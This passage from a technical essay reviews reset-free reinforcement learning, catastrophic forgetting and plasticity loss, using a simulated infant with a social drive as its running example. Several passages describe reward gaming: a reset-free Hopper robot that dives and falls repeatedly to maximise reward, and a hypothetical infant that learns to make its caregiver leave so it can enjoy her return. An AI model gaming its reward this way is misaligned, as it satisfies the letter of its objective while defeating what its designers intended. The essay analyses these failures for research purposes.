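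Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, looked for the cause of the first failure. They used the SAC algorithm on a modified Reacher task whose target moved only after the arm had touched it. They removed the resets that had returned the arm to its starting position every 50 steps without moving the target. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned far more slowly. The arm often stayed still or pressed against its joint limit.

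SAC chooses actions by adding the estimated value of an action to the bonus for variety. Farrahi and Mahmood tested the two separately. When only the bonus guided the arm, it kept reaching targets. When only the values guided it, the arm kept reaching targets if the value network was randomised afresh at every step, but with a random network that never changed, it reached none in the second half of the run. Their explanation is that the network comes to rate some states far above others, and the agent commits to those states for too long. For example, a simulated infant that was once cuddled by the front door might stay there for weeks.

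Two repairs recovered the lost performance in simulation. One was layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and the other made the agent's actions more varied whenever its average reward stopped improving. On a real robot arm, only the second repair worked and layer normalization led to emergency stops, though each was tested in just one run. Neither repair changed the reward, so the original failures came from the learner.

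Resets can also help by saving time. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes experiments that randomly returned an agent to the start without erasing anything it had learned. These resets could cut short long, fruitless journeys and so let the agent find rewards more often. But a reset also sets back an agent that was already getting close to a reward.

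### Worlds with no way back

More exploration helps a stuck agent only if there is a way out. Wan and colleagues therefore chose "weakly communicating" worlds, in which an agent can get from any state to any other, except for some transient states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. Without this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy, because the agent might get stuck in a poor state before it has learned to avoid it. The condition fails for Hopper, a one-legged robot, because it can't get up after a fall.

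In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens when the condition fails. In their simplest task, a robot has to pass a sink that pulls harder than its motor can push. They also built a twin task whose sink has the same size and position but pulls with only 0.8 times the motor's full force. With the largest sink, the reset-free methods they compared, including some built specifically to work without resets, ended almost all test runs trapped in the original task and none in the twin. An agent with regular resets almost never ended a run trapped in either task.

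An experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to push an object across a table had a similar result. As the goal moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 percent. Shaik and Venkataraman then put a shelf just below the edge, where the arm could still reach. The object left the table as often as before, but the arm could always get it back.

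The chance of staying free shrinks just as the weight on a starting value does, with the risk of entering a trap at each step in place of the learning rate. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 leaves a 90 percent chance of staying free for 1,000 steps, a 37 percent chance for 10,000 and about 1 chance in 22,000 for 100,000. An agent with episodes of 1,000 steps runs the same risk per step but starts each episode free. In a single unending life, the chance of never being trapped stays above zero only if the risks at all steps add up to a finite sum, so the agent has to learn caution fast enough to keep that sum finite.

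Caution can also prevent an agent from succeeding. Shaik and Venkataraman gave one agent a safety system that always correctly identified which states were traps. The agent was never caught, but with the largest sinks it never reached its goal either. Similarly, an infant could avoid ever offending the neighbour by never going next door.

Social life has its own traps, such as a neighbour who moves away after a quarrel. Strictly speaking, a caregiver who never forgets anything breaks the weakly communicating condition. Her memory is part of the world's state, so once she remembers a bite, the world can't return to a state in which she doesn't. In practice, it may be enough that later kind treatment leads her to act much as she did before. If it doesn't, one early accident could determine the course of the whole childhood, whatever drive the infant has, so a designer would have to check this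 before the run starts.

### The same reward without an ending

Removing episodes can also change which behaviour a reward encourages. Hopper's usual reward gives the agent 1 point for each step without a fall, adds points for forward speed, and deducts points for effort. In the episodic version, a fall ends the episode, so the agent loses everything it could still have earned.

Farrahi and Mahmood put the robot back on its foot after a fall and let the run continue. SAC often earned more reward per step than it had in episodes, but it did so by diving forward, falling and diving again. Between one fall and the next it earned less than 1,000 points, about what Hopper gets for standing still through a full episode. The agent had maximised its reward correctly, so to get hopping back, the experimenters removed the constant point per step and subtracted 500 points for each fall.

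Wan and colleagues saw the same pattern in other robots that were reset after falling. They compared agents trained to count rewards after the reset with agents trained to count only those before it. With TD3, Humanoid agents that counted rewards after the reset earned 7.92 per step and fell about 112 times in 10,000 steps, while those that didn't earned 5.67 and hardly ever fell.

A social drive could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an infant has a drive that rewards its caregiver's return, and training episodes end whenever she leaves the house. The infant never experiences her coming home, and if her company is also pleasant, it has good reason to keep her from leaving. In a continuous run, it might learn to make her leave every morning because it enjoys her return. The reward function is the same in both cases, so testing the drive only in short episodes would be misleading.

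### Steady comfort and distant consequences

A social drive would probably need two features that cause trouble for these algorithms. The first is a long time horizon. A simulated infant that makes a decision every second with a discount factor of 0.999 looks about 1,000 steps ahead, or 17 minutes. A month is about 2.6 million steps, so the infant can't learn to be kind today for the sake of a friendship next month unless it gets more immediate rewards along the way.

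The other feature is steady comfort. If the caregiver is nearly always at home, a drive that makes her presence pleasant adds almost the same amount to every reward. In a task without episodes, adding a constant to all rewards can ruin learning even though it does not change which policy is best, since every policy gains equally.

To see why, split the value of a state into two parts:

v(s) = r̄ / (1 − γ) + d(s)

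Here r̄ is the average reward per step, and d(s) is how much better or worse this state is than usual. Only d(s) helps the agent choose. With an average reward of 1, the part shared by all states is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Adding 100 to every reward raises it to 10,100 even at 0.99. If a network has to learn this large number separately for each state, its errors can hide a half-point difference between comforting the caregiver and ignoring her.

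Wan and colleagues also measured losses as a percentage of an agent's advantage over random behaviour. On Ant without resets, raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced that advantage by 21 to 60 percent, depending on the algorithm. Swimmer was an exception, where TD3 and SAC did far better with the higher factor. On Pusher, adding 100 to every reward reduced the advantage of DDPG and TD3 by over 230 percent. A loss of more than 100 percent means that an agent has become worse than random.

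The remedy they tested is reward centering, a method from earlier work by Abhishek Naik and colleagues. The agent keeps a running estimate R̄ of its average reward and subtracts it from each reward before learning:

δ = R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ then corrects both the value estimate V(s) and R̄. With centering, adding 100 to every reward changed the Pusher results by less than 2 percent for all four algorithms. Centering helped less with long horizons. TD3 still lost 66 percent on the Ant without resets when the discount factor rose to 0.999. Wan and colleagues suspect this is because none of their algorithms could master that task.

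Without centering, an experimenter who compared a warm household with a cold one might find that infants from the warm one behaved worse, possibly because of the size of the numbers in their networks.

### What a lifelong learner would have to show

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, list ten properties that a lifelong learner should have. The first sets the test conditions and has three parts. The learner should be task-free, meaning that nobody tells it which task it is on or when the task changes. Its life should be non-episodic, with no reset that restores an earlier state or erases the consequences of its actions. It should also learn online, changing its behaviour in response to new experience for as long as it runs. An agent can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

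A simulated childhood should meet all three. The caregiver may ask the infant to fetch a cup, because an ordinary request doesn't break the task-free rule, but the program may not signal to the learning algorithm that weaning has begun. The experimenter can label the run in any way, because a boundary counts only if the learner uses it or something is undone there. Hidden resets are also harmful. If an empty cupboard refills with no visible cause, the infant will find the world inconsistent and can't learn that food runs out.

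The other nine properties include keeping old skills while learning new ones, remembering events over long periods, predicting consequences, and coordinating several plans at once. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent. They call their list opinionated, and they reviewed selected work. A simulated infant could do without some of the ten, but it could hardly do without long memory or the ability to keep learning.

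A small-scale experiment can meet all three test conditions at once. Meinert and colleagues point to a grid-world experiment by Nishanth Anand and Doina Precup, in which an agent learned through one unbroken run while the rewards changed without warning. Benchmarks with other agents are less like a childhood. Melting Pot tests how agents treat unfamiliar partners, but it runs in episodes and freezes the tested agent's weights. In AgarCL, the game continues after the agent dies and reappears, but the other agents are opponents. Meinert and colleagues also warn in their review that tuning an agent's settings over complete lifetimes gives it information that an agent with only one life would not have.

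### A failed learner or a bad drive

Suppose researchers give a simulated infant a drive for sympathy, run its childhood without a break, and find that it grows up to sit in a corner while its caregiver cries. The drive may be a poor one, but the infant may also have stopped exploring, met inputs its network could not handle, or permanently lost the caregiver's trust after an early accident. Meinert and colleagues make a similar point about complex worlds with many agents, where a low score is hard to explain without controlled variations.

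The reward the infant collected is a first clue to the cause. The Humanoid that stayed on the ground earned little, while the diving Hopper earned a lot. If the infant in the corner has suffered from the caregiver's crying for months, it is failing to satisfy its own drive, and the likely cause is the learner or a trap. If it is collecting plenty of reward, sitting in the corner satisfies the drive, and the researchers should look for a fault in the drive or in how they set up the run. To judge what counts as plenty, they could write a simple script for an infant that always offers comfort and measure how much reward it earns.

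They could also repair the learner and leave the drive unchanged, as Farrahi and Mahmood did with their arm. If the infant starts to comfort its caregiver after layer normalization or a period of more varied behaviour, the drive was not the problem. As a third check, they could add occasional resets. Resets that move only the agent's body, like Farrahi and Mahmood's, suit a childhood better than resets of the whole world. The experimenter could carry the stuck infant back to its cot without changing the caregiver, her memory or the broken cup.

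None of the robots in these experiments had a social partner, so the results can't show how often a simulated infant would fail in these ways. A partner might make failure rarer, since parents constantly pick up toddlers who are stuck, which resets the toddler's body while both of them remember what happened. A partner might also make failure more common, because a partner who learns keeps changing the infant's world, while a robot's table doesn't learn from how it has been treated.

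## Experiments on forgetting and on losing the ability to learn

Each robot in those experiments had a single task, but a simulated infant has to learn many things one after another, usually with a single network. This exposes it to both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity. Researchers have studied both problems mostly with images, games and robots, so applying their results to a social agent takes some guesswork.

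### Why new learning overwrites old

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. After each experience, the algorithm measures the error in the network's output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The calculation is based only on the current experience and does not account for the weights' other uses.

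A model with three weights is enough to show forgetting. Suppose the infant predicts the reward for a hug by adding up the weights for what it notices: s for "someone is crying", c for "this is my caregiver" and n for "this is the neighbour's child". All three start at 0. Hugging the crying caregiver gives a reward of 1, and gradient descent splits the credit equally between s and c, so each ends at 0.5. The caregiver then goes away for a week, and the infant meets only the neighbour's child, who is crying but hates hugs, so hugging the child gives a reward of −1. The prediction for the child starts at 0.5 and has to fall by 1.5, again split equally, so s ends at −0.25 and n at −0.75. The prediction for the caregiver has now fallen from 1 to −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, even though the infant hasn't seen her since she left.

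A table with a separate entry for each person would have kept the 1. But the shared weight also gives the infant some idea of how to treat a crying person it has never met, so a designer can't simply remove it. The network could have stored both lessons, since s = 0, c = 1 and n = −1 gives the right answer for both people, but it lost one because they came at different times.

In general, a small step that reduces the error on a new task changes the error on an old one by roughly

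change in old error ≈ −α × (old gradient · new gradient)

where α is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the old error rises. A network that fits the old task perfectly has an old gradient of zero, so the first step does almost no harm, but it moves the weights off their best values and the conflict begins. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) lists conflicting gradients as a major cause of forgetting, along with drift in the network's last layers as they adjust to each new task.

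People also forget, but new learning rarely destroys what they already know, as Parisi, Kemker and colleagues point out in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018). They describe the problem as a dilemma between stability and plasticity, because a learner has to change enough to take in new things without losing old ones. Zero forgetting would be the wrong goal, since a moderate amount of forgetting made learning more efficient in the experiments of *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), even when the task never changed.

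### Replay, protection and separate modules

Some remedies store old experiences and mix them into later training. If the infant replayed its memories of hugging the caregiver while it got to know the neighbour's child, gradient descent would bring the three weights to 0, 1 and −1. Parisi and colleagues relate the method to a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus records events quickly and plays them back to the cortex, which learns slowly.

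Replay requires storing past steps in a replay buffer, which commonly holds one million. An infant that makes one decision per second fills it in less than 12 days. A year takes about 31.5 million steps, or nearly 400 gigabytes if each one includes an uncompressed colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. When the buffer is full, the program usually deletes the oldest entries first, starting with those from infancy. Replay also keeps training the infant on the caregiver as she used to be, which is a problem if she has changed.

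In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained on a growing store of experience tend to overfit to the earliest part and ignore useful evidence that comes later. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved its performance on Atari games and simulated robots. Resetting is sensible for a robot, but in a simulated childhood it could remove the lasting influence of early experience, which is one of the things under study.

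A second family protects the weights that matter most for old abilities. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation or EWC, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

total error = new error + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If the penalty held s and c at 0.5, the infant could still learn about the neighbour's child by moving n to −1.5. The basic method needs only two extra numbers per weight, but each protected lesson leaves the weights less free to change for the next. In *NeuroSynth* (2026), an unprotected agent trained with PPO lost its earlier skills almost completely. EWC preserved some of them but slowed later adaptation.

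EWC also needs to know when a task has ended, so that it can record wᵢ*, but an infant gets no such signal. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that doesn't need the signal because it replaces each weight with a model of a more complex synapse, which reduced forgetting on two simple tasks in sequence. It also describes a method by Elsayed and Mahmood that estimates a weight's usefulness from how much the error would rise without it. That method aims to prevent both forgetting and loss of plasticity.

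The third option assigns different abilities to different parts of the network, or to separate networks. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) compared several versions of this approach with single-network methods. Their agents learned a sequence of tasks in a small grid world, such as picking up objects and unlocking doors, and later met the same tasks again. Their own method, TeLAPA, stores up to 384 varied policies for each task. When a task begins, TeLAPA briefly tests some of the stored policies and continues training from the most promising one.

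| Method | Average success rate | Relative loss on tasks already learned | Steps to regain competence (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on each task in turn | 0.59 | 70% | 6.55 |
| EWC | 0.49 | 2% | 5.58 |
| One stored policy per task | 0.53 | None | 5.49 |
| TeLAPA | 0.71 | 63% | 3.35 |

These are averages over 20 runs, and the uncertainty ranges for the relearning times overlap. EWC forgot very little but succeeded less often than the plain network. TeLAPA forgot a lot but made up for it by relearning quickly. Keeping many policies helped because, in 35.5 percent of the task pairs, the best policy for the old task was a worse starting point for the new one than another competent policy. TeLAPA took 1.3 times as long to run as the plain network and used about 53 gigabytes of memory.

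With separate modules, it is unclear who decides when a developing infant needs a new one. The infant's behaviour towards its caregiver and towards the neighbour could be stored in different modules, and then kindness learned with one might never transfer to the other. TeLAPA also replaces the agent's current weights with a stored set whenever the task changes. This resets the agent to an earlier self, so an infant raised this way would not have a continuous childhood.

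### How a network stops learning

Experimenters test for forgetting by retesting a network on an old task. To test for loss of plasticity, they train the network on a new task and compare how well it learns with how well a freshly initialised network does. If it learns less well, it has lost plasticity, regardless of how well it still performs old tasks.

Three changes inside the network usually accompany the loss of the ability to learn. The simplest is that some units stop responding to any input. Many networks use units that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training makes a unit's sum negative for everything the infant encounters, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is then also zero, so its weights stay fixed unless its inputs change.

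Weights also tend to grow. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 percent and a weight of 10 by 0.1 percent. Large weights can also make the error surface steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows gradient descent.

The third change is that units become copies of one another. Researchers measure this with the effective rank, which roughly counts how many different things a layer's units respond to. It uses the singular values of the layer's outputs, numbers that show how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. If pₖ is the share of direction k, then

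effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, so the four units do little more than one unit could.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that losing the ability to learn is a widespread problem in deep networks. They divided the ImageNet picture collection into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy on new pictures fell from as high as 88 percent on early tasks to about the level of a simple linear model, or lower, by the 2,000th.

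In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At the end it was 5 percent less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Its accuracy on each kind did not depend on when that kind was introduced. This suggests that continued training on old material can remove the effect of the order in which material is introduced, at least in picture recognition.

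Their simulated ant is closer to an infant, because it learns from reward. The floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, and PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same. It improved for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. A learning agent's experience changes as its behaviour changes, so its network can degrade even when the environment stays the same.

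The ant's world reset at least every 1,000 steps, but this did not prevent the damage, which was in the weights and carried over between episodes. Training one infant through thousands of short episodes therefore carries the same risk as running a single long childhood. Among short experiments, only those that start each episode with a newborn avoid this risk.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units a few at a time. It scores each unit by how strongly it affects the next layer:

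u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

At regular intervals the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't change the network's output at first. The algorithm can't replace that unit again for a set number of updates, which gives the unit time to become useful. In the 100-object experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, the algorithm also kept the ant learning.

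Some common tools, such as the Adam optimizer used in most reinforcement learning, made the problem worse. Adam left about 60 percent of units dead on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks. Later comparisons are less favourable to continual backpropagation. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that it failed on a version of the 100-object problem, though it worked on the other tests. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) describes a method that reinitialises nothing and instead adjusts an offset for each unit to keep its activity within a target range. This method beat reset-based ones on image tasks.

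### Partial resets and alternating networks

Replacing a whole unit at once can destabilise a reinforcement learner, because the next layer suddenly gets different inputs. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) instead moves units' weights part of the way back towards random initial values, and further for less useful units.

Their measure of utility is the size of the gradient on a unit's incoming weights, averaged over recent updates and divided by the average for its layer. A utility of 1 is therefore average. Every 1,000 updates, the algorithm calculates a reset fraction r for each unit:

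r = ρ × min(2 / (1 + e^(κ(u − 1))), 1)

Here u is the utility, ρ is the largest reset allowed, and κ controls how sharply the reset falls off for useful units. The incoming weights become (1 − r) times their old value plus r times a new random value, and the outgoing weights are multiplied by 1 − r. With the ant settings, ρ = 0.015 and κ = 16, any unit at or below average utility moves 1.5 percent of the way to a full reset. A unit 10 percent above average moves about 0.5 percent of the way, and one 50 percent above average barely changes.

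These small pulls add up, as the updates to the infant's opinion of a neighbour did. A unit that stayed below average and learned nothing new would keep half of its original weights after 46 resets.

McCutcheon and colleagues tested the method on SlipperyAnt, a version of the ant problem in which friction changed every 20 million steps and could vary a hundredfold. Training lasted 400 million steps, with 15 runs per method. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the runs.

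| Method | Highest return | Return at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no repair | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Calibrated Partial Resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

Shrink and Perturb slightly reduces every weight and adds noise, whether or not a unit is useful. It had almost completely solved the problem in Dohare and colleagues' digit tasks, so success on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work in a long run on a hard one. McCutcheon and colleagues counted a collapse whenever the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. Their method never collapsed. With a threshold of 10,000, two competing methods also never collapsed, though McCutcheon and colleagues object that a method can't fall that far if it never reaches a high return.

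The ant's 400 million steps came from 2,048 parallel worlds, each contributing about 195,000 steps. At one decision per second, that is almost 13 years in total but only a little over two days per world. The experiment shows that one set of weights can remain trainable through a childhood's worth of experience. However, episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so no action could affect the ant's situation more than 17 minutes later.

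*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) resets whole networks. A full reset restores plasticity but normally makes the agent perform badly for a while. To avoid this, *AltNet* alternates between two networks. One controls the agent while the other learns from the same experience and from a shared replay buffer. At fixed intervals, the program resets the active network and the other takes over.

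The AltNet experiments used four simulated robots, each trained for one million steps with either one or four training updates per step. AltNet's average reward over training was about 38 percent higher than that of the ordinary SAC algorithm and 12 percent higher than that of full resets without a twin network. Performance on a four-legged robot declined when the resets stopped after 400,000 steps. It also declined when the buffer was cut from one million steps to 400,000, because the buffer preserves past experience across resets.

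With one update per step, the networks swapped every 100,000 steps. For an infant that decides once a second, this is about 28 hours, so no set of weights would last much longer than two days, and the infant would have to relearn everything from the buffer. If the buffer kept the whole past and the network trained on all of it equally, the infant would resemble the one that keeps a plain average of all its experiences, for which order makes no difference. Early events could still matter by changing which experiences the infant went on to have, but a researcher studying the effect of timing would need a comparison group when using AltNet.

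### Abrupt and gradual change

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) kept the tasks the same and varied how abruptly one replaced another.

In Liu and Mou's main test, a network had to memorise random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, and each new task gave the same pictures new random labels. When the labels changed suddenly, accuracy fell from 100 percent to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. To make the change gradual, Liu and Mou blended the old labels into complete uncertainty and then into the new labels. Depending on the task, they also mixed examples from two tasks in shifting proportions or averaged the pixels of old and new pictures.

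Smaller steps between tasks clearly worked better. Moving from one task to the next in two large steps helped somewhat, while fifty small steps kept accuracy nearly perfect, with a minor loss after task 35 in one experiment. A small language model learning a series of ciphers showed the same pattern. The gain from gradual change was small where plasticity loss was mild to begin with, as in a test with scrambled pictures where accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points.

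Their explanation treats the error as a landscape, and training moves the network downhill into a valley. A sudden change of task puts the network at an arbitrary point in a new landscape, where it may get stuck. If the landscape shifts only a little, the network stays in the same valley and can follow its lowest point as it moves. Liu and Mou prove that the network can keep doing this through any number of small shifts. The proof assumes that each new landscape is a slightly stretched or rotated version of the last, so the valley never disappears, and that training settles before the next shift. Either assumption could fail when an infant starts to walk.

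Dohare and colleagues have evidence that gradual change is not always enough to preserve plasticity. In one test, one bit of the input flipped at a time, and networks built with each of six types of unit did well at first and then got worse. Those networks had just five hidden units and could not represent the correct answer exactly, so they may have been unusually fragile. In another test, the tasks changed only once every million examples, and plasticity still fell. That result doesn't contradict Liu and Mou, because a rare change can still be abrupt.

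Some changes in a childhood are gradual, such as the infant's growth or a caregiver's patience, which may wear down over months. Others are sudden, such as the birth of a sibling or a move to another house. Liu and Mou's experiments also involved no reinforcement learning, while the ant on a constant floor lost its ability to learn even though its environment didn't change. Making the changes in an upbringing gradual would probably reduce plasticity loss, but researchers couldn't rely on it.

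Dividing a simulated childhood into episodes can change the learning problem. If an infant trains on a thousand episodes as a baby and then a thousand as a toddler, it experiences a sudden change that a continuous run would have spread over a year. Shuffling all the episodes together removes the sudden change, but also the developmental order. In either case, researchers could test for lost plasticity, a reduced ability to learn, by periodically copying the infant's network, training the copy on a new game, and comparing its progress with that of a newborn's network.

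### What a reset could do to an attachment

Every method that resets units needs a rule for deciding which ones the agent can spare, and the usual rules could discard units that store an attachment. Suppose some units respond only to the infant's grandmother, who has gone away. Under continual backpropagation, their scores shrink by one percent with each update. After 500 updates without her, less than one percent of the original score is left, and the units are among the next to be replaced. Replacing them removes the units that might have let the infant recognise her after a year.

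Gradient size has a different weakness as a measure of usefulness. Once the infant has learned to predict its caregiver exactly, she causes almost no error, so the units involved have small gradients and the algorithm may pull them towards random values. This should correct itself while she is around, because errors return as soon as the units drift, but nothing corrects them during a long absence. McCutcheon and colleagues warn that large resets can damage useful structure, but their experiments measured how well agents adapted, not what they still knew about tasks they had left. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, similarly warns that badly tuned resets can erase learned knowledge, and adds that full resets work mainly for algorithms with a replay buffer.

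No published experiment seems to have measured whether these resets erase an attachment or a learned social value. Studies of their effect on cooperation are also rare. *PRIME* (2026), which develops a method for drone teams, notes that researchers have examined only a few plasticity methods in cooperative training. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for cooperating agents, found that the agents lose plasticity over more than 10 billion steps, though less than other work would imply. The paper suggests that a separate output layer for each task may have protected them.

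In the closest work, *Stagnant Neuron*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on a series of games. When the teams returned to a game they had once mastered, they could not regain their old level and did worse than beginners. The proposed cause is "stagnant" units, whose gradients have become tiny compared with their weights. The paper's remedy, KNIFE, is meant to restore learning without losing what the team knows about working together.

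KNIFE replaces each stagnant unit with three. One is a frozen copy of the original. The second has fresh random weights and can learn. The third is also frozen and cancels the second's output at the moment of the operation, so the total stays the same:

old output = frozen copy + new unit − the new unit's starting output

An infant would behave the same just after this operation as just before it. Its attachment could be lost afterwards, because the new unit starts to change immediately and the program gradually shrinks the frozen parts, removing them once their weights are close to zero. Liu and colleagues measured how well teams won games and adapted to new ones, but did not test whether an agent still preferred an old partner to a stranger.

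A deeper difficulty is that engineers may count as a fault something that researchers want to study. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) lists overfitting to early coordination patterns among the ways teams of agents fail. A private game that an infant and its caregiver invented in the first month is also an early coordination pattern. If it survives for years, a researcher studying attachment would want to know why, even though an engineer might want to remove it.

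An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would raise identical infants with one caregiver, remove her for a few simulated months, and then bring her back along with a stranger who behaves in the same way. During her absence, some infants would have unit resets, some would have a repair without resets, such as the offsets in *Load Balancing Neurons*, and some would have no repair. If only the infants with resets treated her no differently from the stranger, the resets would have erased the attachment. The researchers would also have to check that all the infants could still learn a new game, since an infant that has stopped learning would easily keep its attachment.

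### Keeping the past outside the weights

Agents built on large language models usually keep their weights fixed, so new learning can't overwrite what the weights already store. A separate program saves notes about past conversations and adds the relevant ones to the model's input later. These notes have their own limits, which recent tests have begun to measure.

For *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) wrote a program that invents a fictional person's life as a list of facts, with the dates on which each is true. The program then has a language model turn the list into chats and emails, so the correct answers exist before the text does. Spencer compared five memory systems on about 380 questions covering six such people, after three weeks of history and again after nine.

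The best system at three weeks kept a short, carefully edited summary and answered 94.2 percent of questions correctly. It had to drop older material to stay within its size limit, and by nine weeks its accuracy on questions about the earliest period had fallen from 96.3 to 72.2 percent. A system that stored facts in a graph, along with who had stated them, overtook it. The most reliable design combined a full archive with an edited summary and reached 93.2 percent at nine weeks. Giving the model the entire history worked about equally well but used roughly twice as much input per question.

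Spencer cites other results that support the same conclusion. Pakhomov and colleagues found in 2025 that for fewer than about 150 conversations, reading all of them works better than looking things up. The same year, Hu and colleagues tested whether memory systems could replace outdated facts with new ones, and two widely used systems scored 18 and 7 out of 100 on the simpler questions. In a 2026 test by Patel, one system's accuracy on updated facts fell from 68 to 28 percent as the conversations became 24 times longer. An infant would need this kind of updating when its caregiver's habits change.

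Nine weeks is a small part of a childhood, but an archive covering years is affordable if it holds only text. Remembering an event is still different from caring about it. A note can record that the caregiver stayed up all night with the sick infant, but whether that affects how the infant treats her depends on how the model uses the note. In another 2026 study that Spencer cites, He et al. found that agents with nearly perfect scores on a standard memory test did badly when they had to use their memories to guide a series of decisions.

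### Why a trained language model is a poor subject

An innate social drive changes the learner by rewarding certain events. In a language-model agent with fixed weights, a reward can change only the agent's notes. Researchers could write the reward into the notes, as in "being near her felt good", but the model would then act on its general knowledge of what such sentences mean, which comes from human writing that often describes love, guilt and gratitude.

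Training the weights with the drive would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a language-model infant comforts its crying caregiver 90 percent of the time without the drive and 93 percent with it. Because the infant already comforted its caregiver most of the time, the test can't show whether the drive would have produced kindness in a learner that started with none, which is what its designers want to know. Even a harmful drive might look safe for a while if habits learned from text hid its effects.

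Spencer cites a memory test called MemGym in which leading models answered 70 to 85 percent of the questions from what they had learned in training, without needing the memories under study. Replacing real people and places with invented ones prevents models from answering factual questions this way. There is no similar fix for social behaviour, because even if the caregiver is invented, the model has already learned from stories how children treat their caregivers.

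To test what develops from a drive, researchers therefore need a learner that starts without human social knowledge, even though it will be clumsier and take much longer to train. The learner can still have an external memory, as long as researchers treat the rule for deleting memories as part of the design, because that rule could determine how much of its first year the agent can use as an adult. A language model may be more useful as the caregiver, since prior knowledge of how people treat children is an advantage in that role.

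## Experiments with partners who change

When a caregiver learns, ages or hands the infant over to someone else, the infant's environment keeps changing even if the rules of the simulation are fixed. No repair to the infant's own network can remove this difficulty.

### Fixed rules, changing world

Suppose the infant wakes from a nap and wants its caregiver, who is either in the next room or out in the garden. It can either cry or crawl to the garden door. If she is in the next room, crying gets it a cuddle 90 percent of the time and crawling 20 percent. If she is in the garden, crying works 10 percent of the time and crawling 80 percent. These four probabilities stay the same throughout.

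The infant can't see where she is, so it experiences an average over her habits. Let a be the infant's action, b the caregiver's, and π(b | s) the probability that she chooses b in state s. The infant then faces the transition probabilities

P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × π(b | s)

with the sum running over all her possible actions. P contains the rules, and P̄ is the world as the infant meets it. With several partners, the sum covers every combination of their actions.

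In winter the caregiver spends 80 percent of nap times indoors. Crying works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and crawling with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so crying is the better action. In spring she takes up gardening and is indoors for only 30 percent of nap times. Crawling is now better, because it works with probability 0.62 and crying with probability 0.34.

An infant that learns by Q-learning may be slow to find this out. Its estimate for crying drifts down and settles at about 0.34, just above the 0.32 it remembers for crawling. If it always picks the higher estimate, it tries crawling again only after a run of bad luck pushes the estimate for crying below 0.32. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate fluctuates by about 0.1, so this happens soon. At a rate of 0.001, it fluctuates by only about 0.01, and the infant could go on crying for a long time.

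The caregiving habits an infant encounters can change because the caregiver learns, ages or takes on a new role, or because someone replaces her. Ageing and new roles mostly happen regardless of what the infant does. A caregiver who has been replaced may come back, so the infant benefits from remembering how to get along with her.

The caregiver's learning differs from other kinds of change because the infant helps to cause it. If she keeps finding the infant at the garden door, she may learn to stay indoors at nap time. Crying then becomes the better action again, and the two can keep adjusting to each other's habits indefinitely.

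All these changes favour an infant that keeps learning. If its learning rate shrank fast enough to preserve the effects of its first year, the infant would be unable to adapt as its caregiver changed during the tenth year.

### A card player with a series of partners

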